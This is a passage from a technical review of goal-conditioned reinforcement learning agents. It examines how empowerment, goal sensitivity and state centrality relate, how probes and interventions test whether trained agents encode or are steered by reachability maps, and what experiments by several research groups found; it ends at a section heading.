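Because the result is only a lower bound, a state with more empowerment can be worse for adapting. The paper compares two states. From the first, the agent can reliably reach either of two targets. From the second, it can aim for any of three targets, but it reaches the chosen one 77% of the time and otherwise lands in one of the other two. The first state has more empowerment (1 bit versus 0.57 bits) but a lower expected best reward (0.80 versus 0.95).

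Part of this gap comes from how the paper scales rewards, since the variance equals the number of targets and so differs between the examples. If both states were in the same world with the same variance, the two-target state would score slightly higher, at 0.56 standard deviations against 0.55. But raising the agent's accuracy with three targets from 77% to 80% reverses the order again, because the three-target state then scores 0.59 while still transmitting only 0.66 bits. The counterexample is sound, but the published numbers exaggerate the effect.

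#### Continuous states

An agent in a continuous world can have many distinguishable outcomes that are practically the same. Suppose 1,000 skills lead to 1,000 distinct points, all within a centimeter of one spot. At γ = 0.9, the agent's empowerment is 0.9 × log₂ 1,000, or about 9 bits. But if the reward changes by at most 1 per meter, the skills' expected rewards differ by at most 0.018. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can be infinite while the benefit for adapting is arbitrarily small. A simulated robot that can place its foot very precisely could therefore look more empowered than one that can cross the maze. Averages of γ^d avoid this problem if the goals are spread evenly over the maze, because a cluster of nearby points then adds little to the average.

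#### Uneven rewards

The guarantee also assumes a reward distribution that treats all states alike. If rewards vary more in some directions than in others, the bound shrinks with the square root of the smallest variance. It can be zero, for example when each of an agent's skills leads to a different room but the rooms always have equal rewards. The choice of skill then doesn't affect the reward, however many bits it transmits. Uneven goals, which can change how states rank by centrality, therefore weaken this guarantee too.

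### Control as a part of success

For an agent that already has a goal, the more relevant quantity is the goal sensitivity of Modirshanechi and colleagues. Let J(s, g, π_g′) be how well the agent does at goal g, starting from s, while it pursues goal g′. Goal sensitivity is

C(s, π) = average over g and g′ of [ J(s, g, π_g) − J(s, g, π_g′) ]

Both goals range evenly over all N states. For persistent goals, and for goals that count only at an exact time, the average success from s is exactly

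J(s, π) = C(s, π) + 1/N

Whatever goal the agent pursues, its probabilities of being in each of the N states at the stopping time add up to 1. If it ignores the command, its average success over all goals is therefore 1/N, however it behaves. Any average above 1/N must come from responding to the command.

The table gives the values for an optimal agent in the six-state world at γ = 0.9. The stopping time is counted from the next step, as in the formulas of Modirshanechi and colleagues. The last column is the agent's effective empowerment with goals as the skills, which is the mutual information between the commanded goal and the state in which the agent stops.

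| start | average success | goal sensitivity | information about the goal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.967 | 0.800 | 2.42 |
| B, C | 0.935 | 0.768 | 2.26 |
| A, D | 0.875 | 0.708 | 1.96 |
| T | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |

When each reward function rewards a single goal, a state's average success equals its POWER, so its goal sensitivity is POWER minus 1/6. In this world, the central states are therefore exactly the states with most control. The match with POWER holds in general for persistent, equally likely goals, because the two formulas are the same. The match with out-closeness also requires the world to be deterministic and to let the agent wait.

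Modirshanechi and colleagues also prove an exact link to the original definition of empowerment. In a deterministic world with exact-time goals, n-step empowerment is log(1 + N·C*), where C* is the highest possible goal sensitivity. For one step from H, C* is 3/6, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. For persistent goals they prove only lower and upper bounds on the information. For H these are 2.30 and 2.52 bits, and the actual value is 2.42 bits.

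The equation fails for goals that the agent only has to reach at some point within a window of time. An agent that starts in A, ignores every command and walks to D passes through B, H and C and arrives within four steps. It therefore succeeds at four of the six goals, or 67%, with a goal sensitivity of zero. For such goals, success is only guaranteed to be at least N/(N − 1) times the goal sensitivity, and the policy with the most control need not be the most successful. A high success rate on JaxGCRL, which counts a single visit to the goal, can therefore partly reflect visiting many states. The share of time spent at the goal is better evidence of control.

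Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021) show in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* that older goal-reaching methods that reward an agent for a small squared distance to its goal also maximize a lower bound on the mutual information between goals and states. They call the bound "very loose" because it relies on a fixed guess about how states reveal goals. They then let the agent learn one part of that guess, the spread to expect in each dimension. In a simulated plane where random forces pushed a point mass along one axis, the learned spread was 1.65 for that axis and 0.37 for the other, so training had identified the dimension that the agent could control.

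### Exercising control and seeking it

Training on many goals raises C(s, π) toward the maximum that the starting state s allows, but it does not reward the agent for moving to another state where the maximum is higher. The equation for average success implies that better goal-reachers have more control, but it only compares policies from the same starting state. These results therefore don't show that training on many goals teaches an agent to seek control.

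In the six-state world, maximizing empowerment and reaching commanded goals lead to opposite behavior. An agent rewarded for one-step empowerment walks to H and stays there whatever the command, so its goal sensitivity is zero and its average success is 1/6. A perfect goal-reacher commanded to go to A stays there, even though only the trap, T, offers less control. If commanded to go to T, it gives up all control. Salge and colleagues also note that an agent that maximizes empowerment will not seek a goal state with little empowerment.

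Seeking control could help an agent that expects to receive new goals later. Ji and colleagues motivate potential empowerment with an agent that must choose where to wait for a task not yet specified. If it has nothing else to do, it should wait at H, because the next goal is on average 1.17 steps away from H and 2.17 steps away from A.

Suppose instead that the agent already has a goal. It receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at goal A, and at a known time it will be given a new random goal. If it leaves A k steps early, it loses k steps of reward. The triangle inequality implies that k steps of travel can bring it at most k steps closer to any new goal, so it gains at most k steps of reward later. Leaving early therefore never increases its total reward, even when training counts success on the new goal as much as on the current one. For example, moving from A to H gives up two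 rewarded steps and shortens the next trip by only one step on average.

The argument has two exceptions. An agent that will receive more goals has a strong reason to avoid T, even when T is its current goal, because it can get no later rewards once it enters the trap. And if a goal gives a reward only on the first arrival, the agent loses nothing by leaving afterward and can use the remaining time to move to H. Both exceptions require training in which the reward for one goal depends on where the agent was when the previous goal ended. The contrastive method described earlier adjusts the policy to raise the score of one goal at a time, and that goal stays in place after the agent arrives. Its objective therefore gives the agent no reason to approach H or avoid T beyond what its current goal requires.

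## Probing trained agents for the map

Contrastive training gives an agent no reason to seek out hubs, but its networks could still contain the facts that make a state a hub. Researchers usually look for such facts with a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from a frozen network's internal numbers. If a probe can predict the distance from A to D using only the encodings of A and D, those encodings contain the distance in some form.

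### Setting up a probe

Suppose we want to know whether the state encoder φ contains out-closeness.

1. Compute the true out-closeness of a few hundred states by searching the world's graph.
2. Run each state through the frozen encoder and record the output. φ also takes an action, so average over the available actions or always use the same one.
3. On some of the states, fit a linear probe, which predicts out-closeness as a weighted sum of the recorded numbers.
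4. Test it on the rest. Hold out whole regions, because neighboring states have almost the same out-closeness and the probe could simply copy it from next door.
5. Repeat the exercise with raw observations, with an untrained copy of the encoder, and with shuffled labels. The evidence is the gap between the trained encoder and these controls.

Out-closeness depends on where a state leads, so it is natural to probe for it in φ. The natural place to probe for in-closeness is the goal encoder ψ. The policy network takes the state and goal together, so its activations change with the goal. To check whether it encodes a goal-independent fact, one can fit a probe on activations recorded under some goals and test it on activations recorded under others.

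Small differences in procedure can outweigh the effect being measured. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next, for an arena of two rooms joined by a door. During training, quick probes for the agent's position explained 99.2% to 99.7% of the variance in one version of the model and 93.1% to 95.3% in another. After Singh repaired a calibration fault in both networks and probed them on the same 4,000 frames, the gap shrank to 0.06 percentage points.

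### Why probes succeed so easily in mazes

In a large maze for the simulated four-legged robot, Sakib and colleagues trained a small neural network as a probe to predict distances from three descriptions of the goal: its raw two-dimensional coordinates, a fixed random projection, and a learned representation. The probe scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on all three.

In a fixed maze, a goal's position determines how far it is from everywhere else. A flexible probe can therefore learn the layout from its own training examples, given any representation that tells positions apart, so the map may be in the probe instead of the agent. Hewitt and Liang raised the same objection to probes of language models in 2019 and proposed control tasks, in which the probe has to learn arbitrary labels. If it learns those too, its success on the real labels is weak evidence that the model represents them.

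Restricting the probe to weighted sums does not always solve the problem. If each of 200 maze cells has its own list of 256 random numbers, a weighted sum can be fitted to reproduce any set of 200 labels exactly. The fitted probe fails on cells left out of the fitting, which is why step 4 matters.

Centrality has the same problem, because in a fixed maze it also depends only on position. A harder test compares states that share a position but differ in centrality, such as the same square in Ji and colleagues' grid with and without the key, or the same junction with the robot standing and lying on its back. Position alone can't distinguish these states, but the key or posture can still be read from the observation, so the controls in step 5 remain necessary.

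### Min-plus decoding

Sakib and colleagues prefer a reading that fits nothing. Their exact goal representation lists the distance from each of a set of landmark states a₁, a₂, … to the goal g. They recover the distance from any state s by taking the shortest trip through a landmark:

d̂(s, g) = min over i of [ d(a_i, s) + d(a_i, g) ]

With A and C as landmarks in the six-state world, the estimated distance from B to D is the smaller of two sums, 1 + 4 = 5 for A and 2 + 1 = 3 for C. The estimate of 3 is correct. In a world where every trip takes as long as its reverse, the triangle inequality ensures that no sum is less than the true distance. The estimate is exact when some landmark lies on a shortest path.

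The formula measures the first leg backward, from the landmark to s. This doesn't matter in Sakib and colleagues' mazes, but it gives a wrong distance when s is a trap. For the trip from T to D, landmark C gives 2 + 1 = 3 steps, although the trip is impossible. In a world with one-way steps, the first term should be d(s, a_i).

When every cell of the maze was a landmark, the decoded distances matched the true ones to within a millionth of a step. Distances decoded from a table of random numbers had a rank correlation of 0.004 with the true ones. Unlike the fitted probe, this decoding method can give a negative result.

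The method decodes a list of distances, so applying it to a contrastive goal encoding requires building that list first. One can do this by computing the critic's distance from each landmark to the goal, with the self-score correction. Comparing the distance decoded from the list with the critic's direct estimate shows whether the critic's long distances agree with its short ones. This tests only consistency, since the distances could agree with each other and still be wrong.

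Sakib and colleagues also looked for this calculation inside a policy. They gave some policies an attention layer, which assigns a weight to each of 256 landmarks for every pair of state and goal and could in principle pick out the landmark with the shortest total distance. Over 4,096 pairs, two trained policies gave that landmark 1.59 and 1.43 times as much weight as chance would. They gave more, 2.52 and 1.85 times the chance weight, to the landmark nearest the goal, which a rule that ignores the agent's position would pick. Routes through the most heavily weighted landmark averaged 9.0 and 11.8 cells, compared with 5.4 for the best landmark and 11.3 for a random one. The policies were attending to the goal's neighborhood, but the first result would have looked like evidence of a map if the weight on the landmark nearest the goal had not been checked.

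### Reading out-closeness from an inner product

Some critics allow a reading of centrality that fits nothing either. The dual goal representations of Park and colleagues come from a value function of the form φ(s) · ψ(g), which equals −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ) for a goal d steps away. The average of several inner products with φ(s) is the inner product of φ(s) with the average vector. If ψ̄ is the average of the goal encodings, then

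out-closeness(s) = 1 + (1 − γ) · φ(s) · ψ̄

For H at γ = 0.9, the six goals have values −1.9, −1, 0, −1, −1.9 and −1. Their average is −1.133, and the formula gives 0.887, the same figure as before. For T, five goals have value −10 and one has value 0, so the formula gives 0.167.

A single direction in the encoder's output therefore ranks every state by out-closeness, and finding it requires no labels. Once we have ψ̄, we can extract the centrality of H from the representation of H alone, which meets the definition of readout almost by construction. Recovering out-closeness from such an encoder with a linear probe would confirm that the critic is accurate on average, but it would not show that training had singled out hubs.

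The shortcut depends on the type of critic. With a contrastive inner-product critic, φ(s) · ψ̄ is the average raw score, which follows a KL divergence and can rank states differently. With a critic that uses negative Euclidean distance, no direction in the encoder's output gives the average score, because an average of distances is not a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs. Most of the recent agents use this second type, so a linear probe for out-closeness could tell us something new about them.

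### Norms, walls and visit counts

The norm of an encoding, its length as a vector, can also be measured without any fitting. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) examined norms in contrastive agents that collected all their data while pursuing one difficult goal. In one task, a robot arm had to move a block from one bin to another. A random policy never succeeded in 75 million steps, while the contrastive agents first succeeded after 9,329 attempts on average.

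Liu and colleagues took a goal encoder from before the agent's first success and computed the squared norm of its output at many random positions, with the gripper and block together at each one. The norms were high at the wall and floor of the bins, which the arm cannot pass through. Average norms along the agent's paths also closely tracked the training loss, and they hypothesize that norms reflect what the agent has learned about its environment. The evidence is a picture of one task, without a measured effect.

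The norms of an inner-product critic's encodings are hard to interpret because different norms can produce the same scores. Suppose the critic encodes two goals as (3, 0) and (0, 2). If we double the second coordinate of every goal encoding and halve the second coordinate of every state encoding, all the scores stay the same. But the second goal becomes (0, 4), so it now has the larger norm instead of the smaller. Which version a network learns depends on its initial weights and the optimizer. Distance-based critics have the same problem, since adding one vector to all the encodings changes their norms but none of the distances.

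Norms can also reflect how often the agent has visited a state. The successor representation, an older relative of the contrastive critic, is a table of the expected discounted number of visits to each state from each starting state under the agent's current policy. In *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (2020), Machado, Bellemare and Bowling showed that while an agent is still learning this table, starting from all zeros, the norm of a state's row acts as a count of past visits. They rewarded agents for reaching states with small norms, which made them explore.

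A count can be mistaken for centrality. For example, suppose an agent in the six-state world makes each of the 25 possible trips once, by the shortest path, and each visit to a state moves that state's row total 10% of the way to its final value.

| state | visits | row total, as share of final value | out-closeness at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 21 | 0.89 | 0.887 |
| B, C | 16 | 0.81 | 0.858 |
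| A, D | 9 | 0.61 | 0.804 |
| T | 5 | 0.41 | 0.167 |

Partway through training, the row totals rank the states exactly as out-closeness does. Once the table converges, every row, including the trap's, sums to 1/(1 − γ), so the ranking disappears. Since agents pass through hubs often, a norm that only reflects visit counts will look like a map of reachability.

In a contrastive critic, the effect may be the opposite. The ideal score includes −log p(g), so rare goals score higher from the states that lead to them, and their encodings may need larger norms. The arm can never be inside a wall, so the high norms of wall positions could reflect rarity, or extrapolation to inputs that never occurred in training. Comparing the walls with open positions that the agent had not yet reached would help distinguish a representation of obstacles from a response to unfamiliar inputs.

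The useful control for claims about centrality is an agent whose visit counts don't match centrality. For instance, if half its training goals were A, the agent would visit A far more often, but A would be no better connected.

### Distances at different scales

A value map colors each position in a maze by the critic's score for one fixed goal, so it shows reachability for that goal only. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared value maps from critics with 4 and 64 layers in a maze where the four-legged robot must walk around a wall. The shallow critic gave high scores near the start, which is close to the goal in a straight line but on the other side of the wall. The deep critic's scores were highest around the goal and fell along the route away from it. This suggests that the shallow network had learned something like straight-line distance and the deep one something closer to travel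 time. The comparison covers a single goal, as most such checks do.

An agent sometimes benefits more from a better policy than from a better map in its critic. When Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues deepened the policy and the critic separately, deepening the critic helped more in an arm-pushing task, while deepening the policy helped more in a different maze.

*Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains encoders contrastively on pairs of observations from a random walk through a maze. The encoder receives an observation and the number of steps τ that separate the pair, so each position has a different encoding for every τ. The ideal score is log [p(y | x, τ) / p(y)], the contrastive log-ratio for a fixed waiting time. After training, Kong and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the distance separating two encodings and the length of the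 shortest path between the two positions. They counted pairs at most 8 steps apart as near.

| steps τ | 1 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near pairs | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| far pairs | −0.01 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

With τ = 1, the encodings order near pairs almost perfectly but contain no information about the order of far pairs, while with τ = 256 they order far pairs almost perfectly but distinguish near pairs poorly. By analogy, a critic trained with a single γ is probably most accurate over a limited range of distances.

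This result uses the encodings directly, without a fitted probe, which makes it the best direct evidence that contrastive encoders can contain a maze's distances. But Kong and colleagues report no untrained encoder for comparison, and straight-line distance would order many of the near pairs correctly. The encoders also have no trained policy, so a separate planner picks each step by its predicted improvement in the score. One version of the planner reached 97% of randomly chosen goals in this maze and 85% in a larger one, so the scores were good enough to navigate by.

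Their mathematics also suggests how a bottleneck might appear in such scores. For a random walk in which every step is reversible, the ideal score is

log [ 1 + Σ_j λ_j^τ · u_j(x) · u_j(y) ]

Each u_j is a pattern of positive and negative values over the states, and it fades by a factor of λ_j with each step. In two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, the slowest pattern to fade is positive in one room and negative in the other. At long horizons, two states therefore have a positive score if they are in the same room and a negative score if they are in different rooms. The pattern is close to zero in the doorway, so a doorway state's scores with all other states should also be close to zero. Nobody seems to have tested this inference, and near-zero scores would not be unique to bottlenecks, because the slowest pattern in a single open room also passes through zero along the middle line.

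This theory does not cover one-way steps. When both members of a pair share an encoder, as in some of Kong and colleagues' models, the score is the same in both directions, so the trap would again look escapable.

What the encoders contain also depends on where the agent went. When Kong and colleagues confined the random walk to a quarter of the maze, the same planner's success on the benchmark's standard tasks fell from 92% to 9%. Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, isolated the effect of experience by giving all their agents the same network and training objective, which was to predict the next position in a branching maze with 127 nodes. Some agents explored, while others mostly pursued a reward. Across 30 runs, the internal states of the exploring agents followed the depth of the maze more closely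 and separated inward from outward moves more cleanly. Although these agents do not take goals as input, a probe that fails on a goal-conditioned agent may likewise fail because of the agent's narrow experience and not its training method.

### Encoders trained for control

Empowerment-based training aims directly at control, so its encoders are a natural place to look for information about control. In these methods the agent practices a set of skills, and a second network, the discriminator, guesses from a starting state and a later state which skill the agent was using. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, split the discriminator into a forward encoder for the starting state and a backward encoder for the later one. They prove that if both encoders keep only what helps identify the skill, the forward encoder gives two states the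 same encoding when the same outcomes are available from both, and the backward encoder does so when the agent reaches both in the same ways.

If a door is open half the time, at random, the same actions lead an agent to "beside an open door" and "beside a locked door", so the two states have the same backward encoding. Their forward encodings differ because the open door gives the agent much more control over what happens next. Someone who probed only the backward encoder for control would wrongly conclude that the agent had missed this difference. The two encoders of a contrastive critic differ in a similar way, so a probe for control should start with φ.

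Bastankhah and colleagues checked the asymmetry in a small world where they could compute the optimal skills exactly. One pair of states differed only in their backward encodings, and another pair differed only in their forward encodings. When they forced the first pair's backward encodings to match too, the empowerment of the starting state fell from 0.69 to 0.

The experiments on trained networks used METRA, a skill-discovery method whose symmetric embedding cannot show this asymmetry. They covered a point in a maze, a four-legged robot and a simulated kitchen seen through a camera, all with added random inputs that the agent could not influence. Each test varied one input at a time and measured how much the encoding changed. The variance was roughly 1,000 times larger for the controllable inputs than for the noise in all three environments. The encoding also stayed insensitive to noise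 that followed patterns absent from training. In the maze, a linear probe recovered the agent's coordinates from the encoding almost perfectly.

These results show that the encoders keep what the agent can control and discard what it cannot. But an encoder that output only the agent's two coordinates would pass both tests without representing which positions give the agent the most control. Bastankhah and colleagues also prove that in some worlds the two encoders together miss features that matter for control.

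Singh's results in a two-room arena show that recovering an agent's position from its network is weak evidence that the agent can reach distant goals. Linear probes on the two networks Singh compared explained more than 99.7% of the variance in position. Yet among three trained models, the two that predicted the next step most accurately ended farther from distant goals than an agent taking random actions, and the least accurate planned best over long distances. Singh trained each configuration only once, and the agent plans with a world model instead of a goal-conditioned policy, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

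### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

The either-or goals of Richens and colleagues let us look for a map without inspecting the networks' internals. Suppose we want the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. We give the agent a choice between two goals. One is that at most r of n attempts at a in s lead to s′, and the other is that more than r do. Each goal requires a different first action, so the agent's first move shows which one it is pursuing.

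A competent agent bets on "more than r" when r is small and on "at most r" when r is large. It switches near the median number of successes, which is about nP. If P = 0.1 and n = 100, the chance of at most 9 successes is 45% and the chance of at most 10 is 58%. A perfect agent therefore switches at r = 10, and we can infer from this that P is about 0.1.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only where the two options are almost equally likely to succeed. If its success rate is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in P is at most

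√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the bound is 0.048 with 100 attempts and 0.005 with 10,000. With n = 1, the denominator is zero, so there is no bound.

By repeating this for every state and action, we obtain all the transition probabilities, from which we can compute every distance and centrality. This argument is much stronger than a probe in one respect: the model comes from the agent's own decisions, so no probe could have memorized it. But the map appears only after we do the calculation. A policy stored as an enormous lookup table would also satisfy the theorem, though no part of it would represent a distance or a hub. We also cannot test most of the agents discussed here this way, because they take states as goals and "at most 10 of 100 attempts" is not a state.

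### The missing probe for centrality

No published work appears to have probed a goal-conditioned agent's networks for out-closeness, betweenness or empowerment. Probes so far have covered distances, positions, obstacles and controllable inputs. Ji and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no earlier work using temporal distances to identify central or bottleneck states.

The experiment would need little compute, because a grid with a key and a few one-way doors is small enough for exact calculation. Such a grid also contains pairs of states that share a square but differ in centrality. One would train contrastive agents on many goals, then probe the state encoder and the policy's hidden layers, with visit counts as an additional control. A positive result is likely in the encoder if the critic is accurate.

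Probe results for the policy are harder to predict. Garcin and colleagues found that a policy with its own network discards most information about dynamics, which suggests that a probe would find little. If a probe did recover a state's centrality from the policy's hidden layers, even under goals the probe was not fitted on, the policy would contain information it does not need for the current goal. Showing whether that information affects the agent's behavior would then require changing that part of the representation and watching where the agent goes.

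## Testing whether the map steers behavior whatever the goal

A probe can decode a state's centrality from a network even if the agent's behavior doesn't depend on that information. To see how centrality could affect behavior, we can split the critic's score into parts and check which ones influence the agent's choice of action.

### Which parts of the score can move the agent

Any critic's score is the sum of four terms:

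f(s, a, g) = b(s) + c(g) + u(s, a) + w(s, a, g)

The term b(s) is the average score in state s over all actions and goals. The term c(g) is what goal g adds to the score on average, including the −log p(g) of a contrastive critic. The term u(s, a) is how much higher action a scores than the average action in s, averaged over goals. The term w is the remainder, and only through it can the goal change how the actions rank.

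A greedy actor picks the action with the highest score. For a given state and goal, b and c are the same for every action, so the choice depends only on u + w. If b(H) perfectly encodes the centrality of the current state H, a probe will find it there, but replacing b(H) with any other number would not change the agent's actions.

The goal-averaged term u can steer behavior whatever the goal. Suppose the critic in the six-state world is accurate and counts from the next step, as in training. An action's score, measured in steps, is then a constant minus the distance to the goal from the state the action leads to. From B, stepping right leads to H, which is 1.17 steps from the goal on average. Staying at B leaves the agent 1.5 steps away on average, and stepping left to A leaves it 2.17 steps away, so u is highest for stepping right. At A, u is also highest for stepping right, and at H it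 is highest for staying. An actor that used only u would therefore walk to H and stay there, whatever goal it was given. This is an inference from the decomposition, and nobody has reported it in a trained agent.

A nonzero u is not a sign of bias, because an accurate critic has one too. Adding the correct w gives back the true distances, and the agent takes shortest paths. The trouble starts when w is too weak. If w shrinks to a fraction k of its correct size, the actions rank according to

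k · (score for the commanded goal) + (1 − k) · (average score over all goals)

The agent then acts as if its command were right with probability k and the goal could otherwise be anything. If it is in B and its goal is A, it steps left when k is above 0.4 and stays in B when k is between 0.25 and 0.4. It steps the wrong way, toward H, only when k is below 0.25, which means the goal signal has lost more than three quarters of its strength.

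That could happen if the commanded goal is unlike anything in the training data, or if the policy network has learned to ignore the goal because the state alone usually predicts the right action. Even then, the agent may not be pulled toward a hub. If most training goals lie in one corner, u points to that corner. With the forward InfoNCE loss, u also contains the state-action term that training leaves undetermined.

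*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes agents that maximize empowerment in a maze and settle in a similar place, but those agents are rewarded for control. In the decomposition, the settling behavior is what remains of ordinary goal-reaching when the goal is removed.

Being at H often is not in itself evidence of a pull toward it, since an efficient agent has to pass through H on 12 of the 25 possible trips. Thorstad notes that many arguments that agents will pursue something because it is useful assume that agents are well modeled as having and optimizing goals. The decomposition does not need this assumption, since it depends only on whether the agent's actions would change if u did.

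### Agents drawn to whatever resembles the goal

The best causal evidence comes from contrastive agents that collect all their data while pursuing one difficult goal. In their 2025 study of these agents, Bastankhah and colleagues asked why they explore so well without any reward for exploring. Their analysis starts from the assumption that training aligns the encoding of a state and action with the average encoding of the states that follow. Taking the inner product with the goal's encoding gives

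φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = average over future states s_f of ψ(s_f) · ψ(g)

Maximizing the critic's score is then the same as maximizing a reward collected in every state, equal to the similarity between that state's encoding and the goal's. The agent should therefore head for states whose encodings resemble the goal's, even if they are far from the goal.

Early in training, all encodings are nearly alike, so every state is similar to the goal. The contrastive loss then pushes the encodings of visited states apart. A component they all share doesn't help distinguish them, and because every encoding has length 1, it leaves less length for the components that do. Training removes the shared component, which leaves the encodings of visited states at right angles to the goal's, with a similarity of zero. The agent is then no longer drawn to places it has searched without finding the goal, but it is still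 drawn to unvisited ones. Bastankhah and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which the goal's encoding stays fixed. Once the agent reaches the goal, the states along the successful path have the goal as a true future state, and in their experiments the similarity of those states to the goal rose again.

To test whether this requires a neural network, the researchers used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, and gave each state its own list of 16 numbers. At first, how often the agent visited a state was strongly correlated with how much the state resembled the goal. The correlation turned negative before the first successes and became positive again afterward. The researchers then replaced the lists with a lookup table that held one number for every pair of states, and trained it with the same loss. With the table, the agent needed about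 100 times more samples to find the goal, and its success rate stayed low.

The lookup table, like a reachability map, has one entry per pair, yet it made exploration much worse. This is probably because each entry changes separately, whereas changing a state's encoding changes its score with every goal at once. The compression in the encodings steered these agents, and a complete table of distances would lack that compression.

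Bastankhah and colleagues also changed the encodings directly, in a maze of four rooms joined by doorways. When they set the encodings of a small patch in one room equal to the goal's, the agent visited that room much more often. Even when it reached the real goal, it often detoured into the patch. When they set a whole room's encodings to the negative of the goal's, the agent avoided the room in training and testing, and found other routes to the goal. In a third test, they moved the agent's starting position closer to the goal partway through training. The agent went to the nearest region that resembled the goal, although a shorter path led straight to the goal.

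These experiments show that the encodings cause the behavior, which a probe cannot show. But the patch attracted the agent because it resembled the goal the agent was pursuing, so the effect comes from w. Showing that centrality steers behavior would require changing how central a state appears, without making it look more like the current goal, and seeing the agent respond under many different goals.

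Two further tests help show whether such agents seek options for their own sake. In the first, a number that changed at random at every step was added to the state in one of the rooms. A standard agent with a novelty bonus covered 91% of the enlarged set of states, while the single-goal agent covered 36%. The novelty agent also spent two to four times as long in that room as the single-goal agent. In the second test, the agents could move freely in an extra direction that was irrelevant to the goal. The novelty agent covered 65% of the states and the single-goal agent 40%. Without distractions, the single-goal agent covered more of the maze than the novelty agent (90% against 82%), so poor exploration alone does not explain its lower coverage in the two tests. It was somewhat less inclined to visit extra states that did not help with the goal.

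### Commanding a goal that does not exist

The prediction about H concerns an agent whose goal carries no information. Bastankhah and colleagues came close to testing this when they gave the agent an imaginary goal, a random vector that did not encode any state. The agent explored until it had covered all four rooms. By then the resemblance was zero everywhere, and the agent wandered at random indefinitely without settling in a doorway or anywhere else.

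The form of the critic can explain why. With an inner product, the average score over all goals is φ(s, a) · ψ̄, where ψ̄ is the average goal encoding. To leave the actor with only u, one would have to command ψ̄. A goal vector at right angles to all the state-action encodings gives every action a score of zero, so the agent has no preference. In these agents, u may also be tiny. Bastankhah and colleagues cite a proof that contrastive training tends to spread encodings of length 1 evenly over a sphere. Evenly spread vectors average to zero, and if ψ̄ is zero, so is u. This suggests that normalizing the encodings largely protects an agent from a goal-independent pull. The argument does not apply to the many recent agents that score goals by negative distance.

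In another version of the experiment, the agent received a new random vector as its goal in every episode. It often got trapped in small regions where the resemblance had stayed slightly higher than elsewhere. This looks more like an attraction that persists when the goal changes than any other behavior in this literature. But the experiment doesn't link these regions to centrality, and leftover differences in training would trap the agent in a corner just as they would at a crossroads.

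A third variant used the average of two real goals as the command. The agent reached both goals about equally often, and in many episodes it visited one and then the other instead of stopping between them. This is weak evidence about hubs, because averaging two goals need not favor the middle. If A and D were the only goals in the six-state world, every state in the corridor would be an average of two steps from them, and u would give the agent no reason to stop at H, since a hub stands out only when goals lie in several directions.

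Liu and colleagues had earlier given an agent an unreachable position in a maze as its goal. The agent, which used neural networks, seemed to head for that position and then got stuck, leaving a fair number of states unvisited. The outcomes probably differ because an unreachable position still has coordinates, so a network can treat it like the positions around it, whereas an arbitrary vector has no neighbors. An agent could therefore ignore one kind of meaningless goal but head somewhere specific when given another.

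### Replacing the map with random numbers

Bastankhah and colleagues edited the encodings that an agent had learned. Sakib and colleagues instead replaced the description of the goal that the agent receives, and then did the same for the description of the agent's own position. Each description is a list of 256 numbers, fixed for each cell of the maze. In the exact version, the numbers are distances to or from landmark states. In the random version, they are drawn from a normal distribution and are unrelated to distance.

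The table gives success rates for a simulated four-legged robot in a large maze. The agents learned from recorded data with GCIVL, a method that learns values and then imitates the recorded actions that raise them most.

| What the description contains | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Goal: exact distances | 30.0 |
| Goal: learned description | 32.2 |
| Goal: random numbers | 31.9 |
| Own position: exact distances | 64.7 |
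| Own position: random numbers | 71.5 |

The policy did equally well with all three goal descriptions. It apparently needed only to know which goal it had, and random numbers identify a cell as well as distances do. This fits the earlier finding that corrupting the distances made no clear difference to success.

The same random numbers more than doubled the success rate when they described the agent's own position. Distances were again not the reason, since adding strong noise to the exact distances improved them as a description of position by 19.8 points. Only two of the 29 numbers in the robot's observation give its position, and the agent benefits from anything that makes nearby places easier to tell apart. Sakib and colleagues' richer encoding of position uses only wave-like functions of the robot's coordinates and no maze information. It raised the success rate of an agent with a raw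 description of the goal from 15.7% to 71.0%. Using the learned goal description as well added another 12.9 points, so goal descriptions also help, but less.

The exact description of position also reveals how central the agent's cell is, though Sakib and colleagues do not discuss this. It lists the distances between that cell and the landmarks, and their average shows the cell's centrality. Agents given this description did no better than agents given random numbers, as we should expect if centrality enters the score only through b(s). However, success rates are an indirect measure, and the experiment did not record whether the agents spent more time in central cells.

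These agents may still have a map. The random description removes distances from the input, but the agent still trains a value function on top of it, and that function can learn the distances itself. The experiment shows that an agent does not depend on the map it receives, but it provides little evidence about any map the agent builds.

Agents also seem able to use exact distances if the network has a suitable way to read them. When the policy and the value function each had an attention layer that read the landmarks one by one, performance rose from 30.0% to 63.2% with the exact goal description, but only from 32.2% to 36.1% with the learned one. Part of this gain probably comes from better information about the agent's position, because the layer selects landmarks according to the agent's state, and adding it to an agent that already had a good description of position brought no clear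 benefit. But the layer helped far more with exact distances than with learned ones. Testing the layer with random numbers as the goal description would show whether the agent was using the distances or only a clearer label for each goal.

In one contrary result, from a large maze for a simple point robot, contrastive agents succeeded in 43.0% of attempts with uncorrupted distances and 14.7% to 31.5% with corrupted ones. Sakib and colleagues draw no conclusion from this result because each corrupted version had only two training runs and the uncorrupted runs varied by 17.6 points. Their findings are also limited to navigation. The attention layer did not help on either of two manipulation tasks, and it hurt performance on one.

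### Knowing the distance but not the direction

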